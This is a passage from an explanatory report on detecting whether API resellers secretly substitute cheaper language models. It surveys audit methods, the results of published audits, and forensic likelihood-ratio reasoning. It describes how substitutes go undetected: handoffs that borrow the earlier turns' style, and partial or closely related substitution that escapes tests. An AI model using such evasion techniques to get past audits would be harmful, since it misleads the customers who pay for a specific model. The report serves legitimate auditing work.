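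Across ten pairs of models, the handoff typically multiplied the classifier's odds in favor of the claimed model by nearly 700. To find the cause, the study rewrote the earlier turns and kept the fifth request the same. When another model restated the earlier turns in its own words, the shift shrank by 42% to 66% on a logarithmic scale. When the rewriting imitated a third model's style, the new reply moved toward that model. The continuing model was therefore picking up the style of the earlier turns, and it copied very little of their wording.

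Training the classifier on examples of handoffs helps only if the auditor knows which substitute to expect. It raised detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%, but detection of MiniMax M3, which was missing from the training data, stayed at 55%.

Asking for random numbers partway through the conversation avoids this camouflage. In the study, such prompts exposed every substitute, both before and after the handoff. But they also caused false alarms, because a long conversation changes the genuine model's answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of new conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. With a reference from new conversations, the test flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of attempts. KBF's own rule was more accurate, flagging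 3% of genuine sessions and 97% of substituted ones, but it needs a set of stable facts for each model, and it found only six for one of the three models the study tried.

The study's solution, Lineup, gives the reference the same history as the endpoint. At each audited turn, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the developer's official endpoint, typically four times, and scores all five replies for how much they resemble the claimed model's writing. As in the rank-based test, an honest reply is equally likely to land in any of the five places. With m reference replies, of which b score lower than the reseller's, and no ties, the turn's p-value is

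u = (b + V) / (m + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. A substitute's reply should tend to land near the bottom and give a small u. One turn proves little, since an honest reply comes last a fifth of the time. With four references and a 5% false-alarm rate, a single turn can't expose more than 25% of substitutions, however obvious they are.

The auditor therefore combines k turns with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln u over the turns. For four turns with u values of 0.10, 0.16, 0.05 and 0.30, the total is 16.7. An honest reseller's total would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time, so the auditor rejects the claim.

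With Sonnet and Sol as the claimed models, Lineup flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and detected 81% of 240 substituted ones after four audited turns. Detection ranged from 57% to 97% depending on the pair of models. A fixed threshold detected 77% of the same substituted sessions when calibrated on honest sessions from the same period, so much of the detection power comes from the classifier. Lineup doesn't need those honest sessions, which an auditor rarely has. With a weaker classifier, Lineup detected 75% of substituted sessions, compared with 55% for the fixed threshold.

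An audit of four turns takes 16 calls to the official endpoint, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. The audit costs more if the reseller switches models at random on later turns. In tests with open models, auditing eight turns with eight reference calls each (64 in total) detected 78% of sessions in which the substitute answered half of those turns, and about 35% of sessions in which it answered a quarter.

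The reference calls must also use the same settings as the reseller and happen at almost the same time. In an earlier run, the study collected its references two to four days late and wrongly flagged three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. That run also used a different reasoning setting, so the delay may not be the only cause. *Contagious Fingerprints* advises auditors with limited access to the official endpoint to check fewer conversations and keep the reference calls within the same minute.

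## What audits of commercial services have found

### Llama endpoints in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. They ran Model Equality Testing on each endpoint ten times, using Meta's published weights as the reference, and flagged the 11 endpoints that failed at least half the time. Testing with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive endpoint.

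| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together (each) | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Some of the gaps were large. On the test's distance measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. This doesn't show that Perplexity was running another model. Its replies varied less than the reference's, which would happen if it ran the same model at a lower temperature than the auditors requested. In one published example, the prompt was the start of a book citation, and all three of Perplexity's replies gave the same publisher and year, while the reference's replies differed.

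The 20 endpoints that passed may not all have served full-precision weights, because in this setup the test often missed 8-bit versions. Together passed every test even though it stated that it quantized models. The only other provider that disclosed a change of this kind was Fireworks, which reused stored replies to similar requests. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together, and the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

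### Resellers used in academic research

Zhang and colleagues looked for unofficial resellers in the code behind papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a commercial language model, 21 did so through a reseller. They then searched other code for the resellers' addresses and found 17 resellers and the 187 papers mentioned earlier. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services had shut down by the time the paper was written.

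Between September and December 2025, they audited three of these resellers, labeled A, E and H, chosen because they were popular and accessible and sold a wide range of models. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap, the eight-prompt fingerprinting method, matched 11 of the endpoints to a model other than the one advertised.

| Advertised model | Reseller | Closest match | How the match compares |
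|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | Small open model from another developer |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open model from another developer |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | Small open model from another developer |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat | Version that answers without reasoning first |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Earlier release |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash | Newer release |
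| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger model |

Four of the 11 matches are with a newer or larger model, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. LLMmap may have misidentified some of these.

The matches with GLM-4-9B are also doubtful. On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, the two suspect GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tasks, but a model with 9 billion weights could hardly come that close to GPT-5 in competition math. Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large, solved 3% of the same problems when they ran it. Model Equality Testing rejected both endpoints, so they probably differed from the official GPT-5 in some way. But unless the resellers sent the math problems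 and the fingerprinting prompts to different models, the endpoints probably weren't running GLM-4-9B.

The evidence is more consistent for two other endpoints. Reseller A's DeepSeek-Reasoner behaved like the non-reasoning version and scored 39 points below the official endpoint on AIME. Reseller H's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and its math score also fell sharply. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini, so a buyer who used only GPQA could easily have missed the swap.

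The fingerprinting tool LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy was much lower there than at the official endpoint. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, it scored 83.82% at the official endpoint and about 37% at each reseller. On a legal benchmark, its accuracy was 40 to 43 points lower at the resellers. A fingerprint check alone would have passed all three. Zhang and colleagues think the resellers may be serving the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The resellers' MedQA scores were within a percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or the same software default.

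Zhang and colleagues distinguish an inconsistency, which is any measured difference from the official endpoint, from evidence of substitution, which requires a match with a specific other model. When there is such a match and the reseller sells the endpoint under the original name, they call it a deceptive model claim, though they say the term does not establish intent. The term is unfortunate, because most readers will assume that "deceptive" implies intent. It also covers reseller A's GPT-4o-mini, which resembled a better model, but not the Gemini endpoints, which gave customers far worse medical answers.

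The resellers' account is missing. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers, because a warning might have led them to change how they served the models.

### Gateways that offer many models

A gateway gives customers access to models from several companies through one account. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten gateways, whose names it partly masks. The researchers trained classifiers on replies from the official endpoints of 24 models, then measured what share of each gateway's replies the classifiers recognized as coming from the claimed model. For GPT-5, the share was 97% at the official endpoint. Among the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it was between 89% and 97% at five, and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% at the other four.

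A score of 48% could mean that the gateway sent about half of the requests to another model, or that it changed every reply slightly, for example by adding its own instructions to each prompt. Comparing a gateway's scores across models can help distinguish the two. The gateway o\*ub scored 35% for GPT-5 and 39% for OpenAI's o3, but at least 78% for every other model it offered. A setting applied to all traffic would be unlikely to lower two scores so much more than the rest, so it is reasonable to suspect substitution. The gateway b\*ie scored no higher than 63% for any model, including GPT-4.1 nano, which is so cheap that replacing it would save very little. A general cause, such as added instructions, could explain much of that pattern.

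Lin and colleagues also tested whether models remembered facts over a 25-turn conversation. In all five runs, the official GPT-4o recalled everything at the last two checks. A gateway called a\*yi passed the first of these checks in only one run and the second in two. The gateway may have switched models or dropped the early part of the conversation to save tokens.

A gateway can also serve the right model but overcharge for it. The classifiers recognized 90% of o\*ey's GPT-4o replies, but the gateway billed 63% more than its posted prices and reported usage would give. Eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount for GPT-4o.

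### Resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

In a more recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it answers reliably and that cheaper models tend to miss. They asked each question five times, both at the reseller and at the official endpoint. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more.

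A price gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference. Zhang and colleagues had found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, but with only 24 endpoints they could easily have missed one. Together, the two studies give buyers some reason to be wary of discounts, but they don't justify trusting a reseller because it charges full price.

Some of the differences were very large. One reseller's Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official endpoint answered all of them correctly. Hidden instructions could explain part of the problem. Six resellers failed both this round and a second one 11 to 18 days later. For an identical request, five of those six reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official endpoint did. These resellers may have inserted a long system prompt, or they may have inflated the count.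 Added text can lower scores considerably. In an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when Wu and colleagues deleted an instruction about refusing that was in their own prompt.

When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model in the second round, five were no longer flagged and two were newly flagged. One of the two was GPT-6 Astra from a full-price reseller, which had matched the official endpoint in the first round and now scored 25 points lower. Some of its replies said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others answered the same question correctly. An older model handling part of the traffic would explain this well.

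Passing this test is weak evidence that a service has not substituted a closely related model. In simulations, the researchers replaced a quarter of Astra's replies with replies from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. When they replaced half of the replies, it detected the substitution 78% of the time.

### Kimi K2 and other open models

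Moonshot AI, the developer of the open Kimi K2 models, checks other companies' endpoints for these models. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it wrote that K2's performance varied between providers and that customers had no easy way to check. Its test sends each provider a fixed set of requests in which the model can call software tools. The test then compares the provider's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own endpoint, according to EvalScope's guide to running it, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

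Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* uses one score to measure how well a vendor's endpoint agrees with the official one on when to call a tool, and another to measure how many of the calls are in a valid format. In the results for November 15, 2025, the official endpoint made 1,958 tool calls and the Fireworks endpoint made 1,703, or 13% fewer. All of these calls were valid, so a test of formatting alone would have missed the difference.

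Moonshot's investigation of poor scores mostly points to faulty setups. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes a significant portion of the early complaints to incorrect sampling settings, which it now blocks on its own endpoint. It later found a widespread gap between third-party endpoints and its own, and began working with the developers of inference engines, including vLLM, to fix the causes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer running K2 on that engine had to debug the model's tool calls, and it advises users to download versions of K2 with a corrected chat template. The template arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads, so a provider with an outdated one can fail Moonshot's test while running the correct weights.

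Moonshot is not a neutral judge, since it competes with the providers it tests and uses its own service as the standard. Some in the industry suspect providers of dishonesty. In the Hacker News discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of the gateway Glama wrote that it had removed all third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization", but included no measurements.

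Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, tested a DeepSeek model by sending 600 one-token requests to each of six outside providers and comparing the answers with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own endpoint. All six differed significantly, while a second sample from DeepSeek did not. The closest provider was DeepInfra, whose endpoint was openly labeled as using 8-bit weights. The size of a provider's difference from DeepSeek had little to do with its accuracy on GPQA, so a large difference didn't necessarily mean worse answers.

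### How common is substitution?

Four of these audits gave each endpoint or service a verdict.

| Audit | How the services were chosen | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Nine commercial providers of Llama models | Different output distribution from Meta's weights at both accepted precisions | 11 of 31 endpoints |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three popular resellers, from 17 found through research code | Fingerprint closest to another model | 11 of 24 endpoints |
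| *What the Middleman Delivers* | Chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, with half the sample low-priced | Different accuracy from the official endpoint for at least one model | 9 of 20 resellers in the first round |
| *Ventor-QTest* | Six outside providers of a DeepSeek model | Any significant difference from the official endpoint | 6 of 6 endpoints |

None of the audits drew a random sample of the market, so their results can't be averaged to conclude that about half of all endpoints are fake. Zhang and colleagues studied resellers that get around regional restrictions and break the developers' terms of service, so their results are weak evidence about authorized cloud providers. The overall failure rate of 45% in *What the Middleman Delivers* depends on the choice to make low-priced resellers half of the sample. The same results would imply a rate of 25% if low-priced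 resellers made up a tenth of the market, and 65% if they made up nine tenths.

The share of services that fail an audit also doesn't reflect how much people use each one. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of resellers' privacy, cites an estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's language-model tokens in May 2026. If that is right, even a high failure rate among smaller intermediaries might affect only a small share of all use, though it could still affect a large share of the research that relies on them.

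The failure rate also depends on how much variation the auditor allows. *Ventor-QTest* compared each provider with a single reference configuration and rejected all of them. The API-TAIL study accepted a long list of configurations and rarely flagged an ordinary endpoint. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that continuously scores endpoints, penalizes a provider only for differences it hasn't disclosed. The same endpoint, labeled as 8-bit, could therefore fail one audit and pass another.

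Most of the failures in the table show only a difference in behavior, and only Zhang and colleagues' test identifies a likely substitute. A clear fall in math scores supports that identification in just two of the 11 mismatches, and one of those may be the right model with its reasoning switched off. However, all of these tests can miss partial substitution or a closely related model, so the true number of substitutions could be higher than the number confirmed. The audits show that resellers' customers often get different behavior from that of the official endpoint, but they can't be used to estimate how often another model is responsible. That would require a random sample of endpoints, weighted by traffic, and a test that allows for legitimate differences in configuration.

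## Turning a test result into a likelihood ratio

An audit usually ends with a p-value or a verdict such as "match" or "mismatch". Neither is enough to work out what the customer wants to know, which is how probable it is that the provider is substituting another model. That probability also depends on how often the test would give the same result for a provider that does substitute, and on how common substitution is among similar providers.

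### Why a p-value is not the probability of honesty

Suppose a test flags 3% of honest endpoints, and it has just flagged the one a customer uses. Concluding that this endpoint has only a 3% chance of being honest would be the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence.

Suppose one person in a million has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, and the defendant has it. In a country of 60 million people, about 60 have that profile, so without any other evidence, the chance that the DNA came from the defendant is only about one in 60. A prosecutor might wrongly argue that the defendant has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent.

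A "match" can be misleading too. The rank-based test, for example, did no better than chance at detecting 8-bit Mistral-7B, so a pass doesn't make it any less likely that a provider of that model is serving 8-bit weights.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Let S be the hypothesis that the endpoint substitutes, H the hypothesis that it is honest, and E the evidence. By the definition of conditional probability,

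P(S | E) × P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S)

because both sides equal the probability that S and E are true together. The same equation holds for H. Dividing the equation for S by the one for H removes P(E) and leaves Bayes' theorem in odds form:

P(S | E) / P(H | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | H)] × [P(S) / P(H)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds of substitution before the test. The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, the odds after the test. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the provider substitutes divided by its probability if the provider is honest. If S and H are the only possibilities, odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

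If a test flags 3% of honest endpoints and misses 5% of those that substitute another model, the likelihood ratio for a "mismatch" verdict is 0.95/0.03, so that verdict is about 32 times as probable from an endpoint that substitutes as from an honest one. A "match" verdict is 0.97/0.05, or about 19, times as probable from an honest endpoint as from one that substitutes. An auditor would have to measure the two error rates on endpoints whose model they already know.

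If one endpoint in ten substitutes another model, the prior odds of substitution are 1 to 9. A mismatch raises them to about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. Counting endpoints gives the same answer. Of 1,000 endpoints, 100 substitute, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 27 of the 900 that don't, so 95 of the 122 flagged endpoints are substituting.

| Share of endpoints that substitute | Probability of substitution after a mismatch | Probability of substitution after a match |
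|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 5% |

When only one endpoint in 100 substitutes another model, about three-quarters of the flagged endpoints are honest. The test has the same error rates as before, but there are now 99 honest endpoints that could trigger false alarms for every one that substitutes.

### What a verdict throws away

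A verdict treats a result just past the threshold like one far beyond it. In the earlier example of partial substitution, the auditor flagged any endpoint with eight or more odd replies out of 200, when the expected share was 2% for an honest endpoint and 4.4% for one that diverted one request in 20. For exactly k odd replies, the likelihood ratio is

LR(k) = (0.044/0.02)ᵏ × (0.956/0.98)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

| Odd replies | Verdict | Likelihood ratio of the verdict | Likelihood ratio of the exact count |
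|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Match | 0.36 | 2.1 |
| 8 | Mismatch | 13 | 4.7 |
| 13 | Mismatch | 13 | 274 |

With seven odd replies, the provider passes the test. That pass favors honesty by nearly 3 to 1, although the count of seven favors substitution by 2 to 1. With eight, the p-value is 4.9%, and someone who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would conclude that the provider is 95% likely to be diverting requests. If one endpoint in ten diverts requests in this way, the correct probability is 34%.

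The p-value is misleading here partly because it is a tail probability. It includes the probability of every number of odd replies above eight, although the auditor saw only eight. Dividing one tail probability by another doesn't solve the problem. FRStat, a fingerprint program from the US Defense Forensic Science Center, divides the probability that two prints from the same person would be less similar than the pair in question by the probability that two prints from different people would be more similar. Neumann (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, objects that the result has no clear interpretation and isn't the ratio that the Center's reports describe. For eight odd replies, the same procedure gives nearly 10, about twice the true likelihood ratio.

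### Combining two results

An auditor who has run two tests may want to multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose both tests have the error rates used above, 3% and 5%, and both flag the endpoint. Multiplying gives 32 × 32, or about 1,000. But this is valid only if the tests err independently. For results A and B, the correct calculation is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × P(B | A, S) / P(B | A, H)

The last fraction measures how much B adds once the auditor knows A. Two tests on the same replies will often make the same mistakes. *AgentProv*, for example, found that a changed system prompt could trigger both Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test. Suppose the second test flags 60% of the honest endpoints that the first has wrongly flagged, and 97% of the substituting endpoints that the first has caught. The second test then multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 0.97/0.60, or about 1.6, which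 brings it to about 51. If one endpoint in 100 substitutes, an endpoint that both tests flag has a 34% probability of substituting. Multiplying the two tests' separate likelihood ratios would wrongly give 91%.

Separate replies can cause the same problem, because the provider's settings affect them all. In the earlier example, the model chooses a rare token 20% of the time and a common one otherwise, while a rival chooses the rare token a third of the time. If a 100-token reply contains 33 rare tokens, the rival is about 104 times as likely as the model to produce it. Two such replies seem to give a likelihood ratio of nearly 11,000.

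But at temperature 2 the claimed model also chooses the rare token a third of the time, so an honest provider with that setting would produce these replies just as often as the rival would. When a hypothesis covers several possibilities like this, the probability of the evidence is a weighted average over them:

P(E | H) = Σ_c w_c P(E | H, c)

where w_c is the probability that an honest provider uses configuration c. If temperatures of 1 and 2 are equally likely, the likelihood ratio for one reply falls from 104 to about 2. It stays at about 2 however many similar replies the auditor collects, since they are all equally compatible with an honest provider at temperature 2.

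Multiplying probabilities does work for the tokens within a reply, as long as the settings are fixed. The model calculates each token's probability given all the tokens before it, so the product is the probability of the whole reply. An auditor who has the weights of both the claimed model and a suspected substitute can therefore calculate a likelihood ratio directly from the text. *Fingerprint Analysis with Marked Point Processes* (Forbes, Lauritzen and Møller, 2014) likewise calculates a likelihood ratio for fingerprints directly from the points where ridges end or fork.

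### Likelihood ratios from similarity scores

If the weights are secret, the auditor usually can't calculate how probable a reply is under each hypothesis. A common alternative is to reduce the comparison to a single score, such as the distance between the endpoint's answers and the reference's. The auditor then compares many pairs of samples whose origins they know, and records how often each score occurs when the two samples come from the same source and when they come from different sources. The score-based likelihood ratio for a score s is

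SLR(s) = f(s | same source) / f(s | different sources)

where f is the frequency of the score, or its probability density if the score can take any value. With "same source" on top, a ratio above 1 now favors the provider. In Bruckner's study of one-word answers, for example, a distance near 0.14 was typical of two samples from the same model, so it would favor honesty.

This method's weakness is that a distance measures how similar two samples are but not how unusual their shared features are. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (Neumann and Ausdemore, 2019) illustrates this with blood types. Suppose a suspect's blood type matches a stain at the crime scene. If the type is AB negative, which less than 1% of people have, the match gives a likelihood ratio of more than 100. If it is O positive, which about 40% have, the ratio is only about 2.5. A score that records only whether the types agree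 would give the same ratio in both cases.

Models' favorite numbers vary in the same way. Suppose the claimed model and the endpoint both answer 42 90% of the time. If rival models give that answer 40% of the time on average, a single reply of 42 has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or about 2.3, in favor of the claimed model. If the shared favorite is instead 71, which rivals give 1% of the time, a reply of 71 has a ratio of 90. The distance between endpoint and reference could be zero in both cases. The ratio can also change considerably depending on which rivals are included in the average.

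Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, measured the resulting error in a simulation where the true likelihood ratios were known. The simulation had 1,000 sources, which could represent panes of glass or speakers' voices. The sources' averages varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and measurements from each source varied around its average with a standard deviation of about 1.

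If a suspected source has an average of 2, two traces that measure 4 and 0 are both 2 units from that average. A score based only on the difference therefore gives each a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which is evidence against a common source. The true ratios are about 1.5 for the trace at 4, which supports a common source, and 0.3 for the trace at 0. They differ because few other sources in this population produce measurements near 4, while many produce measurements near 0.

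Morrison repeated the comparison with 100 random samples of the population. The typical error of difference-only scores was 0.192 in the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, or a factor of about 1.6. Calculating the ratio directly from the measurements reduced the error to 0.050, a factor of about 1.1. Scores that accounted for both similarity and typicality could also come reasonably close to the true values if Morrison converted them to likelihood ratios with a suitable statistical model.

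Neumann and Ausdemore are more pessimistic. They examined four ways of building score-based ratios and rejected all of them as substitutes for a true likelihood ratio:

- Comparing pairs drawn from the whole population shows whether two samples share some source, whichever it is. In their simulations, this tended to overstate the evidence for the specific source in question.
- Comparing many traces with one fixed sample from the suspect can give contradictory answers. With two suspects, the ratio can favor B when the examiner compares everything with A's sample, and A when the examiner compares everything with B's.
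- Comparing the suspect's samples with one fixed trace always gives a score ratio of 1, because nobody disputes where the suspect's samples came from.
- Using the suspect's sample as the fixed point in the numerator and the trace in the denominator means that the two halves of the ratio evaluate different evidence.

None of these is the kind of score that worked in Morrison's simulation, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Neumann and Ausdemore also accept that scores may be useful for decisions with known error rates. The problem is multiplying a score-based ratio by prior odds as if it were a true likelihood ratio.

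Bruckner's distances, pooled over 165 models, would fall into the first group. A ratio calculated from them would measure support for the claim that the endpoint and the reference run the same model, averaged over all the models in the study, rather than the claim that the endpoint runs this particular model. In a criminal trial, an inflated ratio for a common source can help convict an innocent defendant, but in an audit it would wrongly reassure the customer.

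An auditor can easily check for the contradiction in the second design. If they suspect that Claude Haiku is answering in place of Claude Sonnet, they can calculate the ratio with Sonnet's replies as the fixed sample, then again with Haiku's. If the two ratios favor different models, the auditor shouldn't report either ratio.

### One number or a range

Forensic statisticians agree fairly widely on the likelihood ratio but disagree about whether an expert should report only a single number. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that a single number hides the expert's assumptions. Bayes' theorem describes how a person should update their own odds with their own likelihood ratio. It doesn't justify having a juror multiply their prior odds by an expert's ratio, which depends on choices the juror might not have made.

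They illustrate this with a textbook case about glass. An examiner measures the refractive index of ten fragments from a broken window and five from a suspect's clothing. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the examiner needs to know how much the index varies within one pane and from pane to pane. A survey of 2,269 glass samples gives a good idea of the variation between panes, but the examiner still has to draw a smooth curve through the data. Three reasonable amounts of smoothing gave likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72.

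Lund and Iyer then tried different assumptions about how glass varies within a pane, keeping only those consistent with 49 measurements from a single window. This also changed the ratio substantially. They propose that experts arrange their assumptions in an "assumptions lattice," ordered from least to most restrictive, and report the range of likelihood ratios possible under each. The ranges narrow as the assumptions become stricter, forming what they call an "uncertainty pyramid."

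The problem is worst for extreme results. Lund and Iyer also simulated 100,000 comparisons between prints from different fingers, and the highest similarity score was 36. For a score of 37, the data give a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit. An auditor has the same problem if an endpoint gets a more suspicious score than any honest endpoint in the calibration tests. The ratio is large, but its size depends on an assumption about scores that nobody has observed.

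A year earlier, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, had argued for reporting a single value. In their view, a probability is already a measure of someone's uncertainty, so putting an interval around it makes no sense. An expert who is unsure how common a DNA profile is should average over the possible values and report the result. If s of the n people in a database have the profile, one such average is

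P(match | another person left the DNA) = (α + s + 1) / (α + β + n + 1)

where α and β express the expert's beliefs before looking at the data, and the extra 1 counts the suspect's own profile. With α = β = 1 and no matches among 100 people, the probability is 2/103. Since a match is practically certain if the suspect did leave the DNA, the likelihood ratio is 103/2, or about 52. With no matches among 1,000 people, it is about 500. So the single number already reflects how little a small database can show. Taroni and colleagues add that a juror can't multiply prior odds by an interval, and that reporting only its lower end would be arbitrary.

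*Uncertainty and LR* (2016), published in the same journal, calls the likelihood ratio the best framework for evaluating forensic evidence but takes a different view of how to handle uncertainty about the ratio's value.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) reply to Lund and Iyer in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, accusing them of attacking a practice that nobody recommends. They argue that jurors must form their own likelihood ratio, and can accept, adjust or reject the expert's after hearing how the expert arrived at it. They also deny that a likelihood ratio has a true value that an expert could get wrong. But they call it good practice to test how the ratio changes with the assumptions, and say that experts already explain their choices in court. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how prominently to show the ratios that other assumptions would give.

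Suppose *API-TAIL*'s test flags an endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B after 200 long replies. The likelihood ratio depends on the share of replies replaced and on whether the auditor assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit that the threshold is meant to guarantee, or 0.2%, the highest rate at any ordinary endpoint.

| Share of replies replaced | Power | Likelihood ratio with 5% false alarms | Likelihood ratio with 0.2% false alarms |
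|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 4 | 95 |
| 10% | 69% | 14 | 345 |
| 25% | 98% | 20 | 490 |

Following Lund and Iyer, the auditor would show the customer all six ratios and explain the assumptions behind them. The auditor would also say that the range is incomplete, because power never exceeded 7% when the substitute's replies came from the developer's own platform. At the 5% false-alarm rate, that gives a ratio of at most 1.4.

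Following Taroni and colleagues, the auditor would give each possibility a weight and report one ratio. If the three shares are equally likely, the average power is 62%. If the false-alarm rate has a 25% chance of being 5% and a 75% chance of being 0.2%, its average is 1.4%. The likelihood ratio is 62/1.4, or about 44. The auditor has to average the powers and the false-alarm rates separately before dividing. Averaging the six ratios with the same weights would give about 236, because the largest ratios pull the average up.

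An auditor can reasonably report both the 44 and the table. A customer needs the single ratio to update their odds, and the table lets a customer with better information replace the auditor's weights with their own. The table matters more in this audit, where reasonable analyses give ratios that differ by a factor of more than 100, than it would for a good DNA sample from one person, where Lund and Iyer expect most reasonable analyses to agree.

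### Who supplies the prior odds

*In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) has the expert supply the likelihood ratio and the court supply the prior odds, because only the court knows the rest of the case. If the police found a suspect 500 meters from a burglary soon afterward and the suspect has no alibi, a judge might start from a probability of one in 100 that the suspect left the DNA found there. If the only link is a search of a national database, the starting probability should be much lower. An expert who chose the prior odds would in effect be deciding the case. Keeping the two roles separate also helps a court avoid the prosecutor's fallacy.

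In a private audit, the customer takes the court's place. The customer knows the price, the contract and any earlier complaints about the provider, but can't look up how many endpoints substitute another model, because no audit so far has sampled the market at random. The customer also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a few odd replies raised the suspicion and the auditor includes them in the test sample, they count toward the likelihood ratio and shouldn't also increase the prior odds.

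Bozza and colleagues recommend trying a range of prior odds to see whether the conclusion changes. With very strong DNA evidence, such as in a paternity case, prior odds of 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 1,000,000 can all lead to the same decision. A likelihood ratio of 32 is much too weak for that, since the same prior odds give posterior probabilities of 94%, 3% and 0.003%.

Without choosing a prior, the auditor can report how high the customer's prior must be to support a given conclusion. With a ratio of 32, a mismatch makes substitution more likely than not if the customer's prior was above about 3%. To be 95% sure after the test, the customer needs a prior of about 38%. How sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do. A 24% chance of substitution may be reason enough to switch providers if switching takes an afternoon, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

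## Choosing the population of alternative models

To calculate a likelihood ratio, the auditor has to decide which models could have answered if the claimed one didn't. Forensic scientists call this set of possible sources the relevant population.

Suppose an auditor asks an endpoint 20 times for a random number between 1 and 100, and it answers 42 twelve times. The claimed model gives that answer 60% of the time. A cheap model from another company gives it 10% of the time, and the claimed model's previous release 55%. If the auditor counts only whether each reply is 42, the likelihood ratio in favor of the claimed model over a rival with rate q is

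LR = (0.6/q)¹² × (0.4/(1 − q))⁸

This is about 3.3 million against the cheap model but 1.1 against the previous release, so the replies provide almost no evidence about which of the two releases answered.

If either could be the substitute, the auditor has to combine the two ratios. Let wⱼ be the probability, judged before the test, that any substitute is model j. Taking a weighted average over the models, as for an honest provider's possible configurations, gives

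LR = 1 / Σⱼ (wⱼ / LRⱼ)

The combined ratio is about 111 with a weight of 99% on the cheap model and 1% on the previous release, but only 2.2 with equal weights. It can never exceed LRⱼ/wⱼ for any alternative j, so one close relative can keep it low even when hundreds of distant models have been ruled out.

### The dispute over DNA subgroups

Geneticists argued about a similar problem in the early 1990s. Laboratories estimated how rare a DNA profile was by looking up how common each part was in a broad group, such as white Americans, and multiplying the frequencies. Lewontin and Hartl (1991), in *Population genetics in forensic DNA typing*, objected that ethnic subgroups within these categories differ genetically because people tend to marry within them. They thought the resulting estimates could be seriously wrong until researchers had sampled many more ethnic groups.

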